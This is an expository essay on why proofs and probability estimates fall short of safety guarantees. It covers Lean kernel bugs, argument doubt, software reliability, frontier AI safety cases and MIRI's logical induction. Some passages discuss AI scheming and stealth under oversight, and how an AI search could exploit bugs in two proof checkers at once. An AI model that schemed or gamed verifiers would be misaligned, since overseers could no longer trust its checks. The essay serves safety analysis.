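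The kernel can have bugs of its own. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof, written with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof because its kernel failed to check part of a certain kind of definition, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. An outdated version of nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted it because of a different bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix for the kernel within an hour of receiving the bug report.

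Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. The Lean team soon had examples. With help from OpenAI, it found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught them all.

Two checkers are much safer than one if their faults are independent, as the simplest calculation for the robot arm assumes for the limiter and the brake. Independence helps less against an AI that searches for anything the checkers will accept, because it can look for a proof that exploits a bug in each. Kumar believes the two bugs coincided by accident, but cannot rule out that the model had seen a report about nanoda.

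Lean has since become less likely to accept an invalid proof, and machine checking has nearly closed the third gap. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that users can run on the same proof. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close human supervision. That proof assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent, and a compiler bug could still introduce errors, so the developers also made a version in another programming language. An undetected error is still possible, but a proof that passes all the current kernels is now among the least likely places to find one.

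The specification gap remains, because Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the statement it is given. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) includes a line of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is never equal to *cⁿ*. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Lean would reject any proof of it. A worse mistake for safety would be a true, validly proved statement that does not mean what its readers think.

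Readers can easily misjudge what a machine-checked proof establishes. OpenAI published 290 papers with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but someone who heard only that the work had been "checked in Lean" might assume so. Even experts may have trouble reading a theorem's statement in Lean. A recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem of algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. The Xena post says its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones.

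*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports a different mismatch, between OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow and its Lean version. This is a problem for anyone using Lean to check the written argument. It matters less for a safety guarantee, because a valid Lean proof establishes the Lean statement whatever the accompanying paper contains. Someone still has to check that the Lean statement expresses the intended result. Szeider did this for OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that it does, with a slightly weaker bound.

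Lean does not test assumptions either. It would accept a correct proof that begins "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true" today, as it would have in 2016. Better verification can reduce what engineers have to take on trust when a program runs on a physical machine. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete program in the form that the processor executes. Engineers who rely on this proof need not trust the compiler, which translates a programmer's code into that form. They still need an accurate model of the processor, and a row-hammer attack would fall outside any model in which memory cells change only on command.

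Muehlhauser expected the specification gap, one of the three that remain, to be especially hard to close for a Friendly AI. Security engineers at least know roughly what they want to prevent. To specify friendliness, someone would have to answer difficult philosophical questions and write the answers as definitions, and Lean could not check whether those answers were right.

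## What does a one-in-a-billion claim mean if the argument may be wrong?

Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. The figure holds only if their argument is sound, and any of the four gaps between a proof and safety could make it unsound. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) work out what probability a reader of the argument should give to the catastrophe itself.

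Let *X* mean that the catastrophe happens and *A* that the argument is sound. The physicists have calculated P(*X* | *A*), the probability of *X* if *A* is true. Since the argument is either sound or flawed, the rules of probability give:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

P(not *A*), the argument doubt, is the probability that the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues set it at one in a thousand for an argument that looks very solid. They also suppose that if the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand.

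| Case | Chance of this case | Chance of catastrophe in this case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument sound | 99.9% | 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion |
| Argument flawed | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

The total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the physicists' figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so if the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

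The same doubt hardly matters for larger risks. If the physicists had calculated a risk of 10%, the total would still be about 10%.

### How often are careful arguments wrong?

One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that an argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues cite a study that found journals had retracted about 63 of every million papers in Medline, a biomedical database. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for misconduct, but many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws.

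Ord and colleagues also looked for error rates in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2% of the drug administrations that researchers have checked, even though lives depend on it. For people who estimate catastrophic risks, who probably have more time and calculate more carefully, Ord and colleagues suggest a rate of about one mistake per thousand simple calculations. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

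None of these figures measures how often a safety argument reaches a false conclusion. A rounding error may not matter, and physicists may make fewer serious mistakes than medical researchers. But showing that any class of argument has an error rate as low as one in a billion would take unusual evidence.

### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually distinguish model uncertainty, about which equations describe a system, from parameter uncertainty, about which numbers to put into them. Ord and colleagues consider this too crude, because it leaves out arithmetic mistakes and failures of the underlying theory. They divide the soundness of an argument into three parts: the theory is adequate (*T*), the model is adequate (*M*), and the calculations are correct (*C*). If the correctness of the calculations does not depend on the other two, then:

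P(*A*) = P(*T*) × P(*M* | *T*) × P(*C*)

If each factor is 99.9%, the probability that the argument is wrong is about 0.3%. "Adequate" here means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics, for example, is false in general but adequate for many calculations.

NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test used a bad model, which left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin's theory was at fault when he used the Earth's temperature and rate of heat loss to estimate that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces more heat.

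People who check an argument may check only one of the three parts. Gwern quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who was asked to check a calculation of whether the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming reported that the arithmetic seemed correct but that he could not vouch for the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen, since nobody could have done experiments at such energies. The man who had asked him replied that he wanted Hamming to check only the arithmetic.

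### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people feared that it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole planet into more of the same. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, on the grounds that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the history of the universe without destroying the stars.

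Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis. If each step has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument is about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

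This case only partly supports the worry. It shows that experts can rely on a flawed safety argument for years, but the corrected risk estimate was lower than the original, so the conclusion seems to have been right.

The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN was that it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. A 2008 analysis by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three reasons not to worry. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged ones that the Earth would have stopped. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The analysis gave no probability of disaster,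 but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference.

Ord and colleagues asked how small the argument doubt and the risk given a flaw would have to be for the experiment to be acceptable, rather than trying to estimate the risk itself. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, its population at the time. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster must be below 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. Even with an argument doubt of only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without further argument, and concluded that CERN's safety report should not be the last word.

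A physicist might well believe that the figure is far below 0.15%, since a mistake in the safety report would not make dangerous black holes likely. Ord and colleagues show that this belief needs a defence, which the 10⁻⁴⁰ estimate does not provide, but they do not show that it is wrong. CERN went ahead, and the collider has since run without disaster. By Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, that record is limited evidence of safety, because nobody would have survived to observe a disaster.

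### Assuming the worst about software

Engineers who assess safety-critical software don't have to guess how likely it is to fail if their claim about it is wrong. They can assume that it always fails in that case.

The question came up in the early 1990s over Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with a software system that shuts down the reactor in an emergency. The original requirement was that this system fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). The experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. After a review of the whole plant, including a simpler backup system, the regulators accepted 1 in 1,000. At one stage, people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as true.

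Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out when this is justified. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − *x* that the software's probability of failure is at most *y*, and will say nothing more. The worst case has the same form as the bound for the robot arm: the probability of failure is exactly *y* if the claim is right and 1 if it is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then:

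(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*

This is Ord and colleagues' formula with the risk set to 1 if the argument is flawed. The expert needs 99.91% confidence in a claim of 1 in 10,000 to justify treating the risk as 1 in 1,000.

The bound *x* + *y* − *xy* equals *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), so it can never be smaller than the doubt *x*. A one-in-a-billion bound therefore requires an expert to be at least 99.9999999% confident in the claim, even if the claim is that the software never fails. Bishop and colleagues mention a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour for some aircraft systems, and ask how confident a regulator should be in such a claim.

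Evidence of good performance helps a great deal at first, because a single successful demand rules out software that always fails. The table shows the worst case for an expert who starts with 99% confidence that the probability of failure is at most 0.05%. In the last column, the expert also gives a 90% chance that the software has no faults.

| Demands handled without failure | Worst case, no claim about faults | Worst case, 90% chance of no faults |
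|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05% | 1.00% |
| 50 | 0.057% | 0.012% |
| 1,000 | 0.050% | 0.003% |

Without a belief that the software might be faultless, no amount of successful operation brings the worst case below the original 0.05%.

These results assume that the demands are typical of real use and independent of one another. Later researchers call the approach conservative Bayesian inference. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point to earlier findings that small departures from independence can change the answer considerably. They also stress that the worst-case beliefs, and so what counts as "conservative", depend on the question. An engineer who wants the chance that a system survives the next thousand demands has to work out the worst case again for that question.

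The record of past performance may also be uncertain. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers an assessor who knows that two failures occurred but not which type each was. The assessor can calculate the confidence for every possible combination of types and use the lowest result.

### When can two arguments multiply?

Two shutdown systems that each fail on 1 in 1,000 demands do not usually make a pair that fails on 1 in a million. Suppose 1 demand in 100 is hard, and each system fails on a tenth of the hard demands and none of the easy ones. Each then fails on 1 demand in 1,000 overall, but both fail together on 1 in 10,000, a hundred times more often than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Experiments have also shown that engineers can't assume separately written programs fail independently.

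In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a case in which multiplication is valid. System A is complex and sometimes fails, while system B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail dangerously however long it runs. Their example is Sizewell B, where the main system had about 100,000 lines of code and the backup needed no software.

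Whether B is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If the probabilities are known, learning that A has failed on a hard demand therefore doesn't change the chance that B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The pair then fails with probability at most *p*A × *p*B, where *p*A is the chance that A fails on a demand and *p*B is the chance that B is imperfect.

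In practice, assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and one mistake could spoil both estimates. For example, if the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs, they may have built both systems to the wrong requirements. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for such shared faults, so the total becomes about *C* + *p*A × *p*B. If *C* is 1 in 100,000, *p*A is 1 in 1,000 and *p*B is 1 in 100, the total is about 2 in 100,000. Improving both *p*A and *p*B to 1 in 10,000 would reduce their product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just above 1 in 100,000 because of *C*.

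British assessors commonly reject any claimed probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, however good the calculation. Littlewood and Rushby interpret these limits as an allowance for doubts that never quite go away.

A proof can raise the probability of perfection but can't guarantee it, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody yet has experience in estimating the probability of perfection. Perfection is especially attractive for a system that must run for a long time, because the risk does not build up with each demand. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* gives lifetime freedom from failure as one of two reasons for using such claims.

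The same reasoning applies to arguments, because an argument, like system B, is either sound or not. Ord and colleagues recommend looking for a second argument that does not depend on the first. Suppose two arguments each establish the one-in-a-billion figure, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw. If the flaws are independent, both arguments are flawed with probability one in a million. If the risk is still one in a thousand when both are flawed, the total is about 2 in a billion, down from about one in a million with a single argument. But if there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that both share a flaw, such as a mistaken theory, the total rises to about 1 in 10 million.

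The three arguments about black holes at CERN use rather different physics, but they all appear in one paper by two physicists, so the arguments may share an error. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that a "red" team try to demonstrate the danger while a "blue" team makes an objective assessment. If a theory predicts smaller, more frequent accidents as well as the catastrophe, researchers can compare those predictions with the record. Ord and colleagues believe such methods could often make errors several orders of magnitude less likely.

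### Confidence in AI safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how much confidence one claim in such a case deserves. The claim is that if criminals used an AI for a new kind of cyberattack, its developer would find out and take it offline within seven days. This requires monitoring to detect the attack within a day, staff to revise the safety case within the next five days, and the developer to shut the system down within another day.

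Each of these three claims rests on evidence and on a justification for relying on that evidence. The step from the three claims to the conclusion also needs a justification, so there are seven things to doubt. The simplest way to combine the doubts is to add them. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, they can total at most 5%, or about 0.7% each if split evenly, so every part needs about 99.3% confidence. Multiplying the seven confidences gives almost the same requirement. Barrett and colleagues expected this to be extremely difficult for any of the claims, and the full safety case has many more claims.

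For a one-in-a-billion doubt about the conclusion, each of the seven parts could have a doubt of only about 1 in 7 billion.

Oddly, with this method, a team that makes its argument more thorough by spelling out more of its assumptions will usually get a lower score. Barrett and colleagues also tried using language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but it doesn't show that they are accurate.

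In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of it that took about four person-months. DeepMind had not stated how confident it was in its conclusion or quantified the doubts it listed. The reviewers considered calculating how strongly the test results supported the claims, but they did not report figures because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. Instead, they described the support in words, as moderate for the claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tests and only weak for the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use.

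The reviewers also questioned DeepMind's argument that an AI would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm under ordinary oversight. In July 2024, however, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone hiding anything. If this premise is false, better stealth tests won't support the conclusion. In Ord and colleagues' terms, this is a problem with the theory, and it would not show up in a calculation that assumed the premise.

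Reviewers sometimes accept a conclusion while doubting the argument for it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", though it found several supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic says that both sets of reviewers of an earlier pilot report also agreed with its assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of the reasoning.

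These reviewers apparently believed that the risk would be low even if parts of the argument failed. They may be right, but that belief needs evidence separate from the argument. A few weeks without an incident is some evidence against frequent harm, but much weaker evidence against harm that the AI would cause only in rare circumstances.

Researchers do calculate confidence levels for machine-learning components in more conventional machines. *CUBICS* (2026), for example, describes how to combine statistical guarantees for particular situations and update the confidence as operating data come in. Calculating confidence is easier when engineers can define what counts as a failure and have seen some failures.

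AI may also change how often safety arguments are wrong. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that AI can now help produce safety documents that look coherent although nobody properly understands them. They propose that whoever approves a system should write down what they do and don't understand, so that others can test the understanding they claim. They designed such tests but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers. Error rates from human work are a doubtful guide to AI-written safety arguments until somebody measures how often those arguments fail.

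### Is the risk given a flaw just a guess?

The formula requires a guess at P(*X* | not *A*), the risk if the argument is flawed, so its total is open to the objection that it is no better than a guess. The table shows how much that guess matters by varying it while holding the calculated probability at one in a billion and the chance of a flawed argument at one in a thousand.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
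|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| Zero | about 1 in a billion |

Leaving the possibility of a flaw out of the calculation is still a guess, equivalent to setting its probability at zero, which few people would defend openly. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the more general point that when doing nothing about a possible disaster is itself one of the options, people have to choose using only rough and disputed probabilities.

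Another objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower than calculated. Ord and colleagues agree that this can happen when the calculated risk is moderate. But a calculated risk of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it could be too low by far more, so doubt about such a small figure nearly always raises the overall risk estimate.

They also consider whether their reasoning would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the risks cancel out. They then apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take published risks at face value, the remaining 10% chance that they are right still raises a published risk of one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

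A flawed argument gives no reassurance, so the estimated risk given a flaw should be roughly what a well-informed person would have believed without the argument. That risk is practically nothing for a pencil but may be large for a powerful AI. Suppose someone would otherwise put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, then reads a safety argument with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw. They should still put the risk at about 1 in 10,000, however small the calculated bound. For the risk to fall to about one in a billion, the chance of a flaw would have to be below 1 in 100 million, about 100,000 times lower than the rate that Ord and colleagues considered optimistic for published science.

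## How did MIRI's research move from proof to probability?

When Ord and colleagues set the chance of a flawed argument at one in a thousand, they included the chance of mistakes in the calculations. Whether a calculation is correct is a mathematical fact, and the standard rules of probability leave no room for doubt about such facts, because they assign probability 1 to every true mathematical statement and 0 to every false one. MIRI's researchers spent several years looking for rules that would allow such doubt. In 2016 they found some and proved that the resulting probabilities behave well in the long run, but the theory puts no limit on the probability of any harm.

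### The 87,653rd digit of pi

Someone who hasn't computed the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi would probably put the chance that it is a 7 at 10%, since each of the ten digits seems to turn up about equally often. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use this digit in *Logical Induction* as an example of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not had the time or computing power to work out. Uncertainty about a coin that has landed out of sight is different, because resolving it requires a new observation, while a person with a computer can work out the digit from the definition of pi.

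In probability theory, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit really is a 7. In standard logic every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be just as certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning requires the probability of a 7 to be zero. The sensible answer of 10% breaks the rule either way. The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem as early as 1950.

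The usual defence of the rules is that a bookmaker can offer anyone who breaks them a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that they will accept and that loses them money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has computed the digit can also take money from anyone who offers bets on it at 10%, and losing to someone who has done more arithmetic is hardly a sign of irrationality. Some philosophers therefore proposed a weaker standard, under which a reasoner only has to avoid losing to bookmakers with limited computing power. MIRI's solution is a version of this idea.

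### Why MIRI took up the problem

An AI that is considering a rewrite can read all of the new code and still not know what it will do in each situation. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein describe this problem in an abstract that MIRI's *New report* (2015) reprints. They write that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty, and that building "highly reliable artificial reasoners" would require a better theory of it. Their research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, lists logical uncertainty under reliable agent designs, alongside decision theory and the problem of trusting a smarter successor.

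An AI cannot straightforwardly prove that its own proofs are trustworthy, and probability seemed to offer a way around this problem too. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents a result by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász about a theorem Alfred Tarski published in 1936. Tarski showed that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence meaning "this sentence is not true", which leads to a contradiction.

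The 2013 team replaced truth with probability. For example, a system might have to assign a probability to the sentence "this sentence has a probability below 50%". If the probability were below 50% and the system knew this, it would have to be certain that the sentence was true and give it 100%. If the probability were above 50%, it would have to be certain that the sentence was false and give it 0%. The only consistent value is exactly 50%, and the system must then be unable to tell 50% from a very slightly lower value. Christiano and his co-authors allow a system to know its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but not exactly. MIRI called this a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The proof showed that suitable probabilities exist but gave no way to compute them.

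This research used formal logic, but MIRI did not expect real AI systems to be theorem-provers. In comments from 2016 on the website of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, a MIRI researcher explained that these systems need not be any more like theorem-provers than people are.

MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reported that the researchers could achieve two desirable properties separately but not together. Shortly afterward, the main result, logical induction, achieved both. The first property is respecting logical relationships between statements before knowing which are true. For example, a program can't output both 0 and 1 on the same run, so the probabilities of those outputs should add up to at most 100% even if nobody has run it. The second is using observed frequencies, as in the 10% for a far-off digit of pi.

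### Prices on sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence of arithmetic has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents stands for a probability of 10%. Prices can change once a day. Meanwhile, a slow theorem-proving program adds to a list of proved statements. On day *n*, for instance, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.

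The traders are computer programs. Each day, a trader takes the past and present prices as input and outputs how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. It must be efficient, meaning that its computing time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Until the theorem-prover settles the sentences, the trader's shares have a possible value for each assignment of "true" and "false" that the list of theorems doesn't yet rule out. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is stuck at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has spent $10, which is the most it could have lost. Every later share costs 50 cents and is worth $1, so the profit grows without limit.

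A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the theorem-prover has shown that at least one of two sentences is true but can't prove either one, and their prices are 20 and 30 cents. A trader that buys one share of each pays 50 cents for a pair worth at least $1.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader can exploit the market. Any sequence of prices that meets it is a logical inductor.

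Suppose each day has its own sentence stating that a certain digit of pi is a 7, and the digits are so far out that no efficient program can compute them in time. If the price were always 15 cents, a trader could sell a share, wait until somebody computes the digit, then sell another. The trader would collect 15 cents every time and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average gain of 5 cents per share. If the price were always 5 cents, a trader could gain as much by buying. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, assuming that a tenth of the digits are 7s and that no efficient program can find a subset in which 7s are either more common or rarer.

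*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the paper, generalises this reasoning. If an efficient method can find a pattern in logic that the prices don't reflect, a trader can use the method to make money. The prices of a logical inductor must eventually reflect every such pattern.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that computes prices meeting the criterion. It first lists all efficient traders by pairing every program with every time limit. A program that doesn't finish within its limit makes no trade that day. On day *n* the algorithm considers only the first *n* traders on the list, so each day's computation is finite.

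The algorithm then runs three routines:

1. The first gives a trader a budget of *b* dollars and scales down any trade that could lose more than the trader has left.
2. The second merges the traders into one large "trading firm". It multiplies the trades of the *k*th trader with budget *b* by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, and includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget.
3. The third chooses the day's prices so that the firm's trades that day can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

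The weights in the second routine limit the firm's total losses from losing traders to $2, so if any trader on the list could make unlimited profits, the firm would too. But the third routine limits the firm's gains to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never reaches $1. Therefore, no efficient trader can exploit the market.

The third routine needs a guarantee that suitable prices exist. If the firm would buy shares in a single sentence at a low price and sell them at a high one, there is a price in between at which it does neither, because the rules require a trader's orders to change without sudden jumps as the price changes. If the firm would buy even at $1, it still can't profit, because a share is never worth more than $1. A theorem of Brouwer's extends this argument to many sentences at once. The algorithm finds the prices by trying sets of fractions until one is close enough.

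The ban on sudden jumps also handles sentences like the one from 2013. Suppose a sentence states that its own price on day *n* will be below 50 cents. If a trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, the market would have no price at which to settle. When orders must change gradually with the price, the price settles so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it will be on.

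### What the theorems establish

The price of every sentence approaches a fixed value. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could make unlimited profit by buying low and selling high.

The final prices are also coherent, meaning they obey the ordinary rules of probability. Every theorem ends at $1 and every statement the axioms disprove ends at $0. If two sentences cannot both be true, their final prices add up to the final price of "one or the other is true".

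A logical inductor's prices can be useful before a proof is found, which coherence in the limit doesn't guarantee. Pricing every sentence at zero and raising it to $1 when a proof turns up would also give every theorem the right final value, but the price wouldn't help anyone who didn't already have the proof. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof covers all inputs, and take far longer to run on each new input. For each input, there is a sentence stating that the output will be 0, 1 or 2. A logical inductor's price for the *n*th sentence on day *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows, even if the program would need millions of days to finish running on the *n*th input.

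The outputs might be an AI's actions, with 0, 1 and 2 as the permitted ones. The price would then reflect a well-founded expectation that the AI will take a permitted action on the next input. That expectation does not extend to every input. If the claim that the AI will always take a permitted action is true but has no proof, its price stays below $1 forever, however many inputs people check. Garrabrant and colleagues could not have avoided this entirely, because earlier work had shown that no computable method can both become certain of every true general claim and be coherent in the limit.

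The prices are also calibrated. If infinitely many sentences are priced close to 80 cents, about 80% of them are true in the long run, provided that the percentage settles. It may not settle when many sentences are true or false together. The paper describes sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the sentences in each group are either all true or all false, depending on a digit that nobody can yet compute. A price of 50 cents is right for each sentence, but after a group of a billion true sentences, nearly all the sentences priced at 50 cents so far have been true, and a later, larger group may reverse this. Shared faults cause a similar problem in Littlewood and Rushby's shutdown systems.

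The last result concerns self-trust. If a sentence's price is assumed to be above 95 cents at some later date, the probability a logical inductor gives that sentence approaches at least 95%, even if the present price is low. The exception is sentences that refer to their own future prices, where trusting the later price exactly would be a mistake. The theorem was progress on the self-trust problem that MIRI had faced with AIs that rely on proof alone.

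### Why no bound on harm followed

These theorems are all about what happens eventually, with no bound on when. The price of the *n*th sentence about the program is within a cent of $1 after some day, but that day might be the tenth or the trillionth.

A better algorithm would not solve this. Suppose a program could compute, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1. Anyone could then determine whether a given sentence has a proof by searching for one while checking whether the price is ever outside a margin after the day computed for it. If the sentence has a proof, the search will find it. If it has none, the price ends up below $1 and will eventually fail one of these checks. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no program can decide whether every sentence has a proof, so no program can compute these days either.

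The criterion also allows any finite number of mistakes. A trader can make at most $1 from one mispriced share, and exploiting the market requires unlimited profit. The market would still meet the criterion if random numbers replaced its first billion days of prices. This may be acceptable for mathematics, where there are always more sentences to price, but a safety engineer may care about a single sentence, such as "this AI's next plan will cause a catastrophe". A logical inductor could price that sentence at a billionth of a dollar when it is true and still satisfy every theorem in the paper.

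The algorithm is also far too slow to run. For every set of prices it tries, it has to check every combination of true and false for the day's sentences. With 300 sentences there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". They compare their work to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which nobody can compute but which influenced practical methods in statistics. The algorithm also can't direct its effort towards a particular question, so an engineer could not focus it on one safety claim.

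MIRI's researchers hoped that AI developers could build practical systems as approximations to an ideal method that is known to behave well. They noted that the same market could also price statements about the physical world, such as the pixels in a webcam image, but left this for later work. Any guarantee about those prices would still not include a date by which they become reliable.

Logical induction made uncertainty about mathematics part of the theory of reliable AI. It gave a principled way to assign probabilities to unproved statements about a program, which had no status under the earlier approach. But a harm bound must also hold for a particular system at a particular time, and somebody must be able to calculate it.

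### Estimating without proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, has worked on a more practical version of the problem. Its researchers want to estimate a particular computation's behavior, such as how often a neural network produces a certain output, by examining how the computation works.

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose that a reasoner should treat two quantities as independent until somebody gives a reason not to, as mathematicians and engineers habitually do. The robot arm's figure of 1 in 10,000 relied on this presumption, so learning about the shared power supply would change the figure. New information can overturn a heuristic argument in this way, but not a valid proof.

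Christiano and colleagues wanted a general procedure, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of such arguments and returns a best guess. They left open whether any procedure can accept the good arguments without also accepting misleading ones. For example, someone who wanted a low estimate could mention only the considerations that lower it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimates would usually be too low, it should already have raised them. Logical inductors satisfy a similar condition, since the current price approaches the expected future price.

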